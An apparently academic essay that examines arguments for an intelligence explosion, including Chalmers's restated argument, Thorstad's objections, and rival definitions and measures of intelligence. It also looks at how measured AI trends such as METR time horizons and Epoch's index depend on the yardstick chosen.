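Chalmers sums up the restated argument as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", and he sorts the obstacles into three matching kinds. Structural obstacles, such as diminishing returns, prevent any interesting ability from amplifying itself. Correlation obstacles arise if an ability amplifies itself but the abilities we care about don't increase with it. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, such as a war or a decision not to build the next system.

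Chalmers lists some of the abilities that make people care about a singularity, such as doing philosophy, creating weapons, taking over the world and being happy. Most of these are not self-amplifying, since being happy, for example, doesn't make anyone better at creating happy systems. They will explode only if they correlate with an ability that is self-amplifying. Chalmers finds such a correlation more plausible for science than for happiness. If there is a correlation obstacle, each generation of machines might program far better than the last but be no better at science, warfare or making peace.

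The original argument has the same problem, but it is harder to see because the word "intelligence" covers both G and H. Chalmers notes that intelligence, depending on how we measure it, might correlate well with calculation and less well with wisdom. When the two have separate letters, anyone who makes the argument has to defend the connection between them.

If H is a named achievement, relabelling cannot create or remove an obstacle of this kind. If there are better and better programmers that can't negotiate a peace treaty, changing the scale won't enable them to do it. Loose tracking then fails, because it requires every system in the class to have the ability once its G is high enough.

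Chalmers therefore weakens the requirements in several ways. The tracking need only hold within at least one type of system, perhaps a family of architectures. In the proof, G′ then becomes the ability to create further systems of the same type. If machines of one design stay good at both programming and negotiation, the argument can proceed with that design alone, even if machines of other designs become excellent only at programming.

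This restriction may slow the growth of G, because the best programmer that a machine can build may not be of the right type. We also cannot define the type as "systems that go on to build much better systems of their own type". Strict tracking might then be true by definition, but we would have no reason to think that we can build even one system of that type.

Chalmers also proposes a weaker assumption, that G tracks H′, the ability to create systems with H, rather than H itself. A great designer need not be happy, but it may well be better than others at creating happy systems. Happiness could then explode along with design ability, either in the designers' own successors or in offshoots that don't design anything. Chalmers thinks that even if design ability correlates only weakly with many other abilities, it will plausibly correlate more strongly with the ability to create systems that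 have them.

This seems right, but it makes the outcome depend more on what the designers want. A machine that could build a negotiator, but cannot itself negotiate, may never build one. The weakening reduces a correlation obstacle but may add a manifestation obstacle, the kind Chalmers considers most serious.

Chalmers also allows G and H to amplify each other. For instance, programming ability might run into the limits of existing computer chips, and skill in chip design might be useless without better software. Systems that are good at both could build successors that are better at both. He regards how much correlation to expect as an open question, but he suspects there will be enough to make any explosion interesting.

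### Turing's computer

Chalmers offers little evidence that any ability amplifies itself. He says that a 10% increase in intelligence-related capacities would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and so to a gain of more than 10% in the next generation. Thorstad regards this as a restatement of the proportionality thesis. If so, Chalmers's only evidence for the thesis is the comparison between Turing and the average person.

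One of Thorstad's objections is that the example comes from a single moment. Sceptics can accept that the thesis was true at some point in the history of computing and still deny that it stays true through a long series of improvements. The moment was also favourable to the thesis, because early researchers had not yet used up the easy discoveries.

Chalmers could fairly reply that he claims only "some plausibility" for the thesis and needs it to hold only for a limited number of generations. But 49 generations is a long way to extrapolate from one example, and a small shortfall in each generation adds up. Suppose that a system with twice the G has 2ˢ times the G′. If s is 1, G′ grows in exact proportion to G. If s is below 1, the first system has 1.1 times our G, the next has 1.1ˢ times the G of the first, and the improvements keep shrinking as G approaches a limit of 1.1^(1/(1−s)) times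 our own level.

| s | Highest level G approaches, as a multiple of ours | Generations to a 100-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 49 |
| 0.99 | 13,781 | 66 |
| 0.98 | 117 | 168 |
| 0.97 | 24 | Never |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.21 | Never |
| 0.2 | 1.13 | Never |

The row for 0.5 is close to Chalmers' illustration of diminishing returns, with gains of 10%, 5% and 2.5%. An explosion does not require strict tracking, since G can still rise 100-fold when s is 0.98, but not when s is 0.97. Nobody could tell from the example of Turing which of those two values is right. A larger first step allows a lower s. If the first machine has twice our G, a 100-fold rise is possible with an s of 0.85.

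Thorstad also objects that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design systems. One reply is to let G in the restated argument be design ability rather than intelligence. Thorstad considers this reply and thinks it fails, because he doubts both that Turing's lead in design ability was small and that the systems Turing designed had any design ability at all.

The doubt about Turing's systems is especially damaging when stated in terms of G′. If G is design ability, Turing's G′ is the design ability of the best system he could create. An early computer could not design anything on its own, so Turing's G′ was close to zero and far below his G, whereas an explosion needs G′ to exceed G. The average person's G′ was also close to zero, and the ratio of two such tiny numbers could be almost anything. If an early computer scored 0.001, the ratio would be 10 if the average person's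 best design scored 0.0001, but only 2 if it scored 0.0005. Turing's career is good evidence that people who differ in design ability produce things that differ greatly in usefulness, but strict tracking is about how well those things can themselves design.

*rebooting the singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a paper addressing the sceptics' case, which the post's author wrote with Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. They distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version with evidence from machine learning, where researchers can now measure what AI contributes to AI research, which they couldn't do in Turing's time.

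### The superteacher

The Berkeley teacher's argument for a "teaching explosion" has the same form as Good's, and the proof's notation helps show where it goes wrong. Let G be teaching ability. We know how to train ordinary teachers, but Chalmers thinks it is far from clear that any simple extension of our methods would produce a superteacher, so G′(us) may not be greater than G(us). He also thinks that strict tracking arguably fails even for ordinary teachers, and that the limits of the human brain may make diminishing returns inevitable for extraordinary ones.

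If s is 0.2, as in the last row of the table, the pupils of a teacher who is 10% better are only 1.9% better at teaching. Each generation of teachers could surpass the one before forever, but teaching would never get more than 13% better than it is now. This is unsurprising, since people have been training teachers for thousands of years without an explosion.

Chalmers says that a defender of the intelligence explosion can argue that designing AI differs from teaching in these respects, but he leaves the details open. One plausible difference is that a machine's capacity isn't limited by the size of a skull. Another is that a successful machine, unlike a successful teacher, can be copied.

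*Rebooting the singularity* considers what would happen if a top laboratory could duplicate Ava, one of its talented machine-learning researchers. It predicts that research effort would grow roughly in proportion to the number of copies, because every copy would be as able as the first, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring engineers has to settle for less and less able ones. A commenter on the post agrees for a couple of copies but expects diminishing returns after that, because all the copies would have the same blind spots and biases, and science depends on disagreement between different people.

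Copying Ava increases the number of researchers but not the ability of each one, so it is not quite the kind of growth that the proof describes. But it shows how two sides can argue about proportionality when they have a unit. They can compare how much research a hundred copies of Ava and a hundred ordinary engineers get done, and neither side can change the result by taking the logarithm of the number of copies.

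## Do rival definitions of intelligence give different answers?

Rival definitions of intelligence can rank systems in different orders, whereas rescaling keeps the order the same. Hutter cites a collection of more than 70 definitions from philosophy, psychology and AI research. A change in order affects more of the argument than rescaling does. AI+ means a machine that ranks above every human, so AI+ could exist under one definition but not under another that ranks systems differently.

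### Several abilities and one score

Suppose we rate systems on coding and planning. System P gets 9 for coding and 3 for planning, while system Q gets 5 and 6. With equal weights, P wins by 12 points to 11. If planning counts double, Q wins by 17 to 15. Q scores higher whenever planning counts for more than four-thirds as much as coding, and we can't determine from the two systems whether the right weight is above or below that. Anyone who combines several AI benchmarks into an index also has to choose weights.

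Weights are only part of the problem, because adding ratings is not the only way to combine them. The next table includes a third system, R, rated 10 for coding and 7 for planning.

| Rule for the overall score | P (9, 3) | Q (5, 6) | R (10, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the ratings | 12 | 11 | 17 |
| Add them, with planning counted twice | 15 | 17 | 24 |
| Multiply them | 27 | 30 | 70 |
| Take the lower one | 3 | 5 | 7 |

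Multiplying the ratings ranks systems in the same order as adding their logarithms, so Q overtakes P if we put both abilities on a logarithmic scale and add them with equal weights. Rescaling a single ability never changes which system is better at it, but it can change which system ranks higher overall.

R ranks first under every rule because it is better than P and Q at both abilities. One system dominates another if it is better at every ability on the list. Dominance holds for any choice of positive weights and any rescaling of the separate abilities, since it depends only on which system is better at each ability. But it leaves many pairs unranked, including P and Q.

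Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is of this kind, because such a machine must surpass people in "all the intellectual activities", including designing machines. (His actual phrase, "far surpass", also requires some idea of distance within each activity.) A machine can get a higher weighted score than people without being better at machine design. Suppose people score 5 for each of ten equally weighted abilities, and a machine scores 10 for nine of them and 0 for machine design. The machine's total is 90 and people's is 50, so it counts as AI+ even though it can't build a successor.

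The weights also affect the date of AI+. Suppose the best human scores 10 in coding and 10 in planning. A machine starts at 8 in coding and gains 4 points a year, but it starts at 2 in planning and gains only 1.

| Weight of planning | Years until the machine overtakes the human |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Same as coding | 2 |
| Twice as much as coding | 3 |
| Ten times as much as coding | 5.9 |
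| Only planning counts | 8 |

The machine is worse than humans at both abilities for the first six months and better at both after year 8, so under every weighting it becomes AI+ somewhere between those dates. If building a better machine takes human-level planning, this one can't start on its successor until year 8, even if we call it AI+ in year 2, when it scores 16 for coding and 4 for planning.

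### The case against a single scale

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there is no single right way to combine abilities into a measure of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and there are a great many possible goals and environments. Producing a single score would require sorting all tasks into types, weighting each type, rating a system on each, and combining the ratings, perhaps with a penalty for doing very badly at something important. If one scoring method gives a system a certain score, they expect that some other method will be about as plausible and give a very different result.

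Chilson and Schwitzgebel give human vision as one example. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't clear that this ability belongs in the same score as solving verbal puzzles. If we leave it out, we ignore a large part of most people's thinking. They also argue that a graph of exponential growth in intelligence needs an axis that ranks systems in a single order. If there is no such order, any exponential growth must be in something other than intelligence.

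The choice of weights would matter less if abilities were strongly correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect only weak correlations in AI systems, because their architecture and training differ so much from human biology and upbringing. Weak correlations also make dominance less likely. Suppose a machine has a 95% chance of beating people at each of 50 abilities. Its chance of beating them at all 50 is 95% if the abilities are perfectly correlated, but under 8% if they are independent, in which case it would lose at two or three on average.

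They conclude that AI will probably keep some weaknesses that humans lack, and that a system with very uneven abilities is more likely than a superintelligence better than us at virtually everything. This forecast about how machines will develop doesn't follow from the claim that intelligence has many dimensions, since a system could be ahead of humans on all of them.

The writer Kevin Kelly makes the stronger claim, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence is not a single dimension. The reply from Princeton CITP compares intelligence to skill at baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, and hit both accurately and with power. Even if we don't know how to weigh these skills against each other, every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all of them, so there is no doubt who is better at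 the job. On this view, machines will surpass us gradually, in more and more dimensions.

A commenter on the post objects that we know what skills a centre fielder needs and can measure them objectively, and asks whether we understand intelligence equally well. The objection is fair, because dominance removes the need to weight abilities but still requires a list of them, and adding one more ability to the list can end the dominance.

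*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) parodies arguments like Kelly's by applying them to the prediction that machines will one day be larger than humans. In the parody, largeness might mean height, volume, weight, or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. There are infinitely many such measures, so any future machine will surely be larger than us on some and smaller on others, and the prediction is "not even wrong". The argument is absurd because ships and cranes already exceed people on any measure of size that anyone would use. A flagpole is a harder case, since it is taller than any person but may weigh less. The parody shows that having many measures of size does not rule out larger machines, but it gives no reason to expect that AI will exceed humans on every measure of intelligence that anyone would use, as a ship does for size, rather than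 only on some, as a flagpole may.

The blog post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* uses the parody to defend the idea of a threshold. It defines artificial general intelligence as the point at which we can no longer find any way in which AI is less intelligent, less capable or less able to act for itself than humans. It may be hard to say exactly when that happens, just as it is hard to name the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee, but it happens at some point.

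The post then concedes that adult humans are not smarter than chimpanzees in every way. It relies instead on what humans can do to the world, such as irrigating deserts, eradicating diseases and driving a car on the moon, and says that chimpanzees survive only because we let them. This replaces dominance with a judgement about which abilities matter. For chimpanzees, that judgement is easy and needs no score. A commenter expects even very capable AI systems to keep doing some things that are stupid and bad for them. The commenter thinks the risk of extinction remains, but that events will look stranger than in the usual stories, where the AI smoothly solves every problem.

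Later writers on the singularity also cite the philosopher Jesse Prinz and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn, two commentators on Chalmers' paper, as doubters of general intelligence. Chalmers answers different objections from them. He takes Prinz to argue that we may well be living in a simulation whose makers would destroy us before we built anything that threatened them. That would be a defeater, but it has nothing to do with measurement. He groups Nunn with Susan Greenfield and Francis Heylighen, who also think that intelligence is more than information processing. Nunn stresses culture, Greenfield understanding, and Heylighen having a body.

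Chalmers replies that we could give an AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems. He also thinks the argument would still work if we defined intelligence as understanding, because systems with greater understanding could create systems with greater understanding still. The argument keeps its form under this definition, but the proportionality thesis becomes a claim about understanding and needs new support. For example, a historian who understands the French Revolution better than anyone else may be no better at building a machine that understands it.

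### An average over all environments

One way to choose weights for an endless list of tasks is to base them on simplicity. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and gave a formula for it:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ

The terms are as follows:

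- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far. Υ(π) (upsilon) is its score.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward in it can't exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
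- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. This length depends on which computer runs the program, so the definition requires a fixed reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth.

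The weights add up to 1 at most, so Υ lies between 0 and 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest score. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation covers infinitely many programs and there is no general method for finding the shortest one. The formula has no term for computing time, so an agent that takes a century over each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves instantly. Chalmers also doesn't count speed alone as intelligence.

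Hutter thinks a maximum intelligence score does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, because much depends on where humans are on the scale. If humans are near the bottom, machines could rise so far above them that outsiders would in effect see an explosion, even though it would end. Machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than humans, but not incomprehensibly so, if humans are already near the top.

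AI++ is defined as a system at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Suppose the mouse scores 0.1 on Υ and the human scores 0.4. If the gap is measured by subtracting scores, AI++ begins at 0.7. If the human scores 0.6 instead, AI++ would begin at 1.1, which no system could reach because the maximum score is 1. A machine could score 100 times as high as the human only if the human scored 0.01 or less. The real scores are unknown because Υ cannot be computed exactly.

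Hutter doubts that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence but can't rule it out. He points out that behaviour people called irrational has often turned out to be rational once someone identified the right goal, so we may be better at achieving our goals than we look. But he knows of no good argument that humans are close to the limit even for biological intelligence.

His suggestion that a tiny lead in Υ could decide who survives or holds power is more plausible given how Υ weights environments. Suppose the shortest program that simulates a drug laboratory is 10,000 bits long. Going from useless to perfect in that laboratory then adds at most 2^(−10,000) to an agent's score, a decimal with more than 3,000 zeros before its first nonzero digit. An agent that learned to do this would probably improve in many other environments too, but most tasks that people care about take place in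 complicated settings with very little weight, so a machine could transform medicine without a noticeable change in its score.

The upper limit can also disappear when the scores are rescaled. According to Hutter, no agent in a computable universe can reach AIXI's score. Dividing 1 by the difference between AIXI's score and an agent's therefore gives a finite number for every machine that anyone could build, and these numbers have no upper limit if machines can get as close to AIXI's score as we like. Hutter expects competition between software agents with ever more computing power to push them towards AIXI. He suggests that an intelligence singularity might simply be a society of such agents, although none would ever score above 1 on the original scale.

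### Whose idea of simplicity?

In 2012 Hutter called this measure objective and unbiased. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that it depends heavily on the choice of reference machine and concluded that it is entirely subjective.

A toy version with three environments shows the problem. Agent M earns 0.9 in the first, 0.2 in the second and 0.2 in the third, while agent N earns 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. On one reference machine, the shortest programs for these environments are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, so the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. On another machine with a different instruction set, the lengths are 3, 2 and 1.

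| Reference machine | Score of M | Score of N |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths 1, 2, 3 | 0.525 | 0.413 |
| Lengths 3, 2, 1 | 0.263 | 0.638 |

If M designed N, intelligence falls from one generation to the next when measured on the first machine and more than doubles when measured on the second, even though neither agent's behaviour changes.

Υ uses the weights directly, so it can be sensitive to the choice of reference machine. One machine can run another's programs with the help of a translator, so switching machines changes the length of any shortest program by at most the length of the translator. A translator of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about a million trillion trillion. Computer scientists often play down the choice of machine because the change in length is limited. When we predict a long series of data, enough data eventually outweighs the difference.

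We can even choose a reference machine on which an agent that never does anything gets an almost perfect score. On this machine, the one-bit program 0 produces a special environment that gives rewards adding up to 1 over time, but stops for good as soon as the agent acts. Every ordinary program still works, but only with twenty 1s in front of it. The special environment therefore has a weight of one half, while all the others together have a weight of less than a millionth. The idle agent scores at least 0.5, and no agent can score more than 0.500001. An agent that acts on its first move scores less than a millionth, however well it does in every other environment.

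Leike and Hutter show that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as we like. They also show that an AIXI built for one reference machine can score as close as we like to the minimum on another.

Most people would reject the machine that rewards idleness as obviously contrived. They seem right to do so, but there is no agreed test for which machines are natural. Someone who appeals to a natural machine is in the same position as Chalmers when he appeals to measures that fit our intuitions. With the formula, people still choose the weights, but they do it by choosing an instruction set instead of a list of tasks, which makes the choice harder to see.

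Leike and Hutter also proved that, over all computable environments, no agent dominates any other, even if we allow ties. If two agents ever behave differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second. Some environments, for example, reward getting sums wrong. So "better at everything" can be true only of a limited list, such as Good's list of human intellectual activities. The concession about chimpanzees was therefore unavoidable, and so is Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point that every intelligence is narrow in some ways. But neither rules out a machine that beats us at everything on a list we care about.

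### Counting past infinity

All the measures so far have used ordinary numbers. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω × 2, and eventually ω².

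A computer program can be a code for an ordinal. A program that prints nothing is a code for 0, one that prints only a code for 0 is a code for 1, and one that prints only a code for 1 is a code for 2. In general, a program whose outputs are all codes for ordinals is a code for the smallest ordinal greater than all of them. So a program that prints codes for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever is a code for ω. The ordinals that have codes are called the computable ordinals.

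Alexander treats an agent as a body of knowledge that a computer program could list, that includes everything that follows logically from it, and that contains no errors. The agent doesn't act or observe anything. He compares it to an intelligent system left alone in an empty room, stating theorems for ever. Its intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal that has a code the agent knows to be a code. An agent that recognised codes only for the numbers up to 5 would have an intelligence of 6, and one that recognised a code for every finite number, but for nothing higher, would have an intelligence of ω.

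This definition is based on a real mathematical ability. Each time we notice a pattern in the codes and write a program that covers the whole pattern, we reach a higher ordinal, but no single method reaches every computable ordinal. Alexander conjectures that each step beyond the earlier methods takes strictly more intelligence than the last.

His main result concerns what he calls total endorsement. Agent A totally endorses agent B if A knows that everything B knows is true, and also knows programs that list B's knowledge. Provided the agents know the basic rule for building codes, A must then be more intelligent than B. The proof goes as follows:

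1. A knows a program that lists every code that B recognises as the code of an ordinal.
2. A knows that B is never wrong, so A knows that everything on this list really is the code of an ordinal.
3. By the rule for building codes, the program that prints the list is itself the code of an ordinal, one greater than every ordinal on the list.
4. A therefore knows a code for an ordinal greater than all those that B knows, so A's intelligence is higher.

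It follows that there is no infinite sequence of agents in which each totally endorses the next. Their intelligence would have to decrease forever, and ordinals can't decrease forever. For example, someone counting down from ω must first step to a finite number, such as a million, and then has at most a million steps left.

Alexander applies this to the intelligence explosion. If one machine designs another, it presumably knows the new machine's code. If the new machine is to be highly intelligent, the designer should also make sure it believes no mathematical falsehoods. The designer would then totally endorse its creation and so be more intelligent than it. Bringsjord had argued that machines can't move into a higher computational class, but Alexander's argument suggests that, under these assumptions, no machine can design a more intelligent one at all. Readers who reject his measure of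 intelligence still have to accept that no chain of total endorsement is endless, since that doesn't depend on the measure.

### Steps that never arrive

Alexander also considers Chalmers' minimum step, δ. Suppose each machine in an endless series is significantly more intelligent than the last. If intelligence is an ordinary number and "significantly" means by at least one point, the series must eventually overtake every other agent, because repeatedly adding 1 eventually passes any number. Alexander objects that this conclusion follows from the structure of the number line and has nothing to do with intelligence.

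He imagines a master designer that builds machines forever, each significantly more intelligent than the one before, but deliberately keeps them all less intelligent than itself. If intelligence is measured in ordinals, the machines could score 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the master could score ω, which is larger than every finite number. This is impossible with ordinary numbers, because scores that keep rising by a full point eventually pass any fixed score.

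Chalmers assumes that intelligence is an ordinary number, which already implies that enough equal steps lead from AI+ to AI++. If AI++ began at ω, a chain that started at a finite score and gained one point per generation would never reach it. This doesn't refute the argument, since nobody has shown that superintelligence is infinitely far above us in this sense. But δ guarantees the conclusion only if we also make an assumption about the kind of scale.

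### How far the theorem reaches

Alexander presents his results as grounds for scepticism about an explosion, not as a disproof. His agents have unlimited time to think, which real agents do not. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, knew its code and could in principle have worked out every move by hand, but they could not play chess nearly as well as it did. A designer may therefore be more intelligent than its machine in Alexander's sense, because of what it could deduce in unlimited time, and still do worse than the machine at every task that must be finished in a practical amount of time.

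Real designers also rarely meet the conditions for total endorsement. The engineers who train a language model have its complete code and parameters, but they do not know that every mathematical statement it produces is true, and they often know that some are false. To connect his theory with real systems, Alexander proposes ordering them to state every fact they know in a certain formal language and then cutting off their senses. He admits that some systems might refuse, fall silent or assert that 1 equals 0 out of spite, and that little follows from his theory about those that do.

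A machine can also learn after it leaves its designer. Alexander replies that at any given time the machine has made only finitely many observations, so we could tell the designer what they were. But that would make the designer better informed than it was when it finished the machine, and the original designer may still rank below what the machine later becomes.

Alexander points out an exception for designers who work together. If two systems each write half of a third system's code and keep their half secret, neither knows the whole code, so the theorem does not apply and the third system may be more intelligent than both. The exception depends on secrecy, because two designers who pooled what they knew would jointly be in the position of a single designer.

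The result about endless sequences is an even weaker objection to Chalmers, who allows his chain to stop after 100 generations. A sequence of total endorsement must be finite, but it could still have 100 members, or a million. Each member would be less intelligent than the one before on Alexander's scale, but could be faster, better at research and more influential in the world.

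## Do measured trends in AI depend on the yardstick?

Thorstad uses measurements of real computers as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He argues that computing power has grown exponentially for decades but has brought linear gains at best on almost any measure of performance. His main evidence is from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which estimates how much performance improves in five fields when computing power rises tenfold.

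| Field | Measure | Gain from ten times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points |
| Protein folding | Match between predicted and real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points |
| Weather | Average error of a three-day temperature forecast | One-third of a degree Fahrenheit less |
| Oil exploration at BP | Share of exploratory offshore wells that succeed | 43 percentage points, after allowing for the easy wells running out |

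The evidence is uneven, with 104 records behind the Go estimate and only five behind the protein estimate. But in every row, computing power has to keep multiplying for performance to keep rising by equal amounts.

Whether progress in chess and Go counts as linear depends on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, counting a draw as half a win. If playing strength is measured by these odds, a gain of 242 points multiplies it by 10^(242/400), or about four. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019, which means their strength grew by 24% a year, doubling about every three years.

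Ord complains that papers overlook the logarithm when they contrast the linear progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere. Thompson and colleagues contrast their finding with the power laws that economists usually assume, in which output is proportional to some power of an input. But chess follows such a law when measured by strength, which rises roughly as the 0.6th power of computing power.

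The other three measures have limits. A protein score can't exceed 100, a drilling success rate can't exceed 100%, and a forecast error can't fall below zero. The forecast error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, and if it kept falling by one-third of a degree per tenfold increase, it would reach zero after about nine more such increases. None of these measures could have shown exponential gains for long. Thorstad's pattern therefore comes partly from his yardsticks, because two are logarithmic and three are bounded.

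Changing the scale does not change how much computing power an improvement takes, though. Going from one chess program to another that beats it by four to one takes about ten times the computing power, whatever numbers we give the two programs. Thompson and colleagues warn that progress in many fields will slow if computing power stops getting cheaper, and that warning does not depend on the scale used.

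An argument for an intelligence explosion needs to measure ability on a scale that reflects how much it helps produce further ability. We can't learn from chess whether that scale is Elo or strength, because chess programs don't design better programs. The right scale would be strength if doubling a system's strength doubled the research it could do, but Elo if each doubling added only a fixed amount of research.

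### One formula, three kinds of chart

Thorstad invites critics to supply other measures that show consistent exponential growth, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible one. The next year METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, began to publish the obvious candidate, time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019.

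In a post on its statistical methods from March 2026, METR (2026) gives the formula that it fits to each model's results. In terms of odds, it is

odds of success = (h/t)^β

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β (beta) determines how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and β is 1. The odds of success are then four to one on a one-hour task, one to one on a four-hour task, and one to four on a sixteen-hour task.

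This is the Elo formula with tasks in place of opponents. The research institute Epoch AI uses a similar formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. The index fits an ability score to each model, and a difficulty and a slope to each benchmark. Adding a fixed number of points to a model's ability multiplies its odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. As with Elo, the scale's zero and unit are conventions.

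The charts look different because METR plots h itself, whereas Epoch plots something closer to the logarithm of h. The next table shows an imaginary series of models whose odds of success on every task rise tenfold each year. It assumes that β is 1 and that a tenfold rise in odds adds 10 points to the index. The tasks in the easy benchmark take people 10 minutes, and those in the hard one take 1,000 minutes.

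| Year | Time horizon | Index | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 minute | 100 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10 minutes | 110 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.7 hours | 120 | 91% | 9% |
| 3 | 17 hours | 130 | 99% | 50% |
| 4 | 167 hours | 140 | 99.9% | 91% |

Progress is exponential when measured by the horizon but linear when measured by the index. By year 2, it seems nearly over on the easy benchmark but has barely begun on the hard one.

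Real benchmarks give similarly mixed impressions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. It scored 62.7% with the neutral software that the organisers use to compare models. Two months after Astra's launch, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of work in fields such as chip design, law and biology, on which the best model scored 12%. A percentage score depends as much on the difficulty of the questions as on the model.

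METR's horizon and Epoch's index agree better than their charts suggest. Using the set of tasks it enlarged in January 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Epoch gives the same models 125.8 and 150 points. GPT-5's horizon is therefore 61 times GPT-4's, while its index score is only 19% higher, but that percentage is meaningless because the index has no true zero.

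A 61-fold rise is about 5.9 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4 index points. Epoch finds that the best score has lately risen by 14 to 15 points a year, and at 4 points per doubling, the horizon would double about every 100 days. METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Two models are too few to establish a conversion rate between the two measures, but they show that a straight line on one chart and an exponential on the other can describe the same progress.

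### Does one number describe a model?

All three yardsticks assume that a single score can describe each system's ability. METR tested something close to this assumption by removing one family of tasks at a time and predicting a model's results on it from its results on the rest. The predictions were best when all models shared the same β and differed only in their horizons, so within METR's set of tasks, adding a second number for each model made the predictions worse.

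However, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates, says that horizons in other fields also grow exponentially but from different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Even within software, a few tasks can greatly change the measured horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set but only 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available tasks. Almost all of its advantage over the previous model on the public tasks came from a few AI research problems that reward step-by-step optimisation. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly reflects the influence of a few tasks on the result.

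An index that covers many fields may not measure one underlying ability, even if a single factor fits years of benchmark data well. Models have improved at almost everything over the years, so their scores on almost any two benchmarks will rise together, even if the benchmarks test unrelated abilities, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both grow with age. A better test for a common ability is whether models released at about the same time rank in the same order on different benchmarks.

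### Hours as a unit

The time horizon has an advantage over Elo and Epoch's index because it is measured in hours, which have an agreed length and a true zero. A two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task, but the horizon only describes the tasks a model can do, and doubling it need not double any ability.

In a note on common misreadings, METR (2026) explains that the horizon measures hours of serial human labour, not how long an AI can work alone. "Serial" excludes work that is easy to divide, so solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times. To measure the hours, METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

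METR's human workers are new to each project, like a new employee or a freelancer, so they take longer than someone who knows it. If insiders needed half the time for every task, all horizons would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. But suppose familiarity helps more on longer tasks, so that insiders need 50% of a newcomer's time for a one-hour task and 29% for a sixteen-hour task. Insider time would then rise roughly as the 0.8th power of newcomer time. Growth would still be exponential, but a doubling time of 131 days in newcomer hours would become 164 days in insider hours.

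The choice of tasks has already made a difference of this size. When METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026, GPT-4's estimated time horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. GPT-5's horizon went from 26 to 61 times GPT-4's, though neither model had changed. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR had changed what it was measuring, so the new figures are not a rescaling of the old ones.

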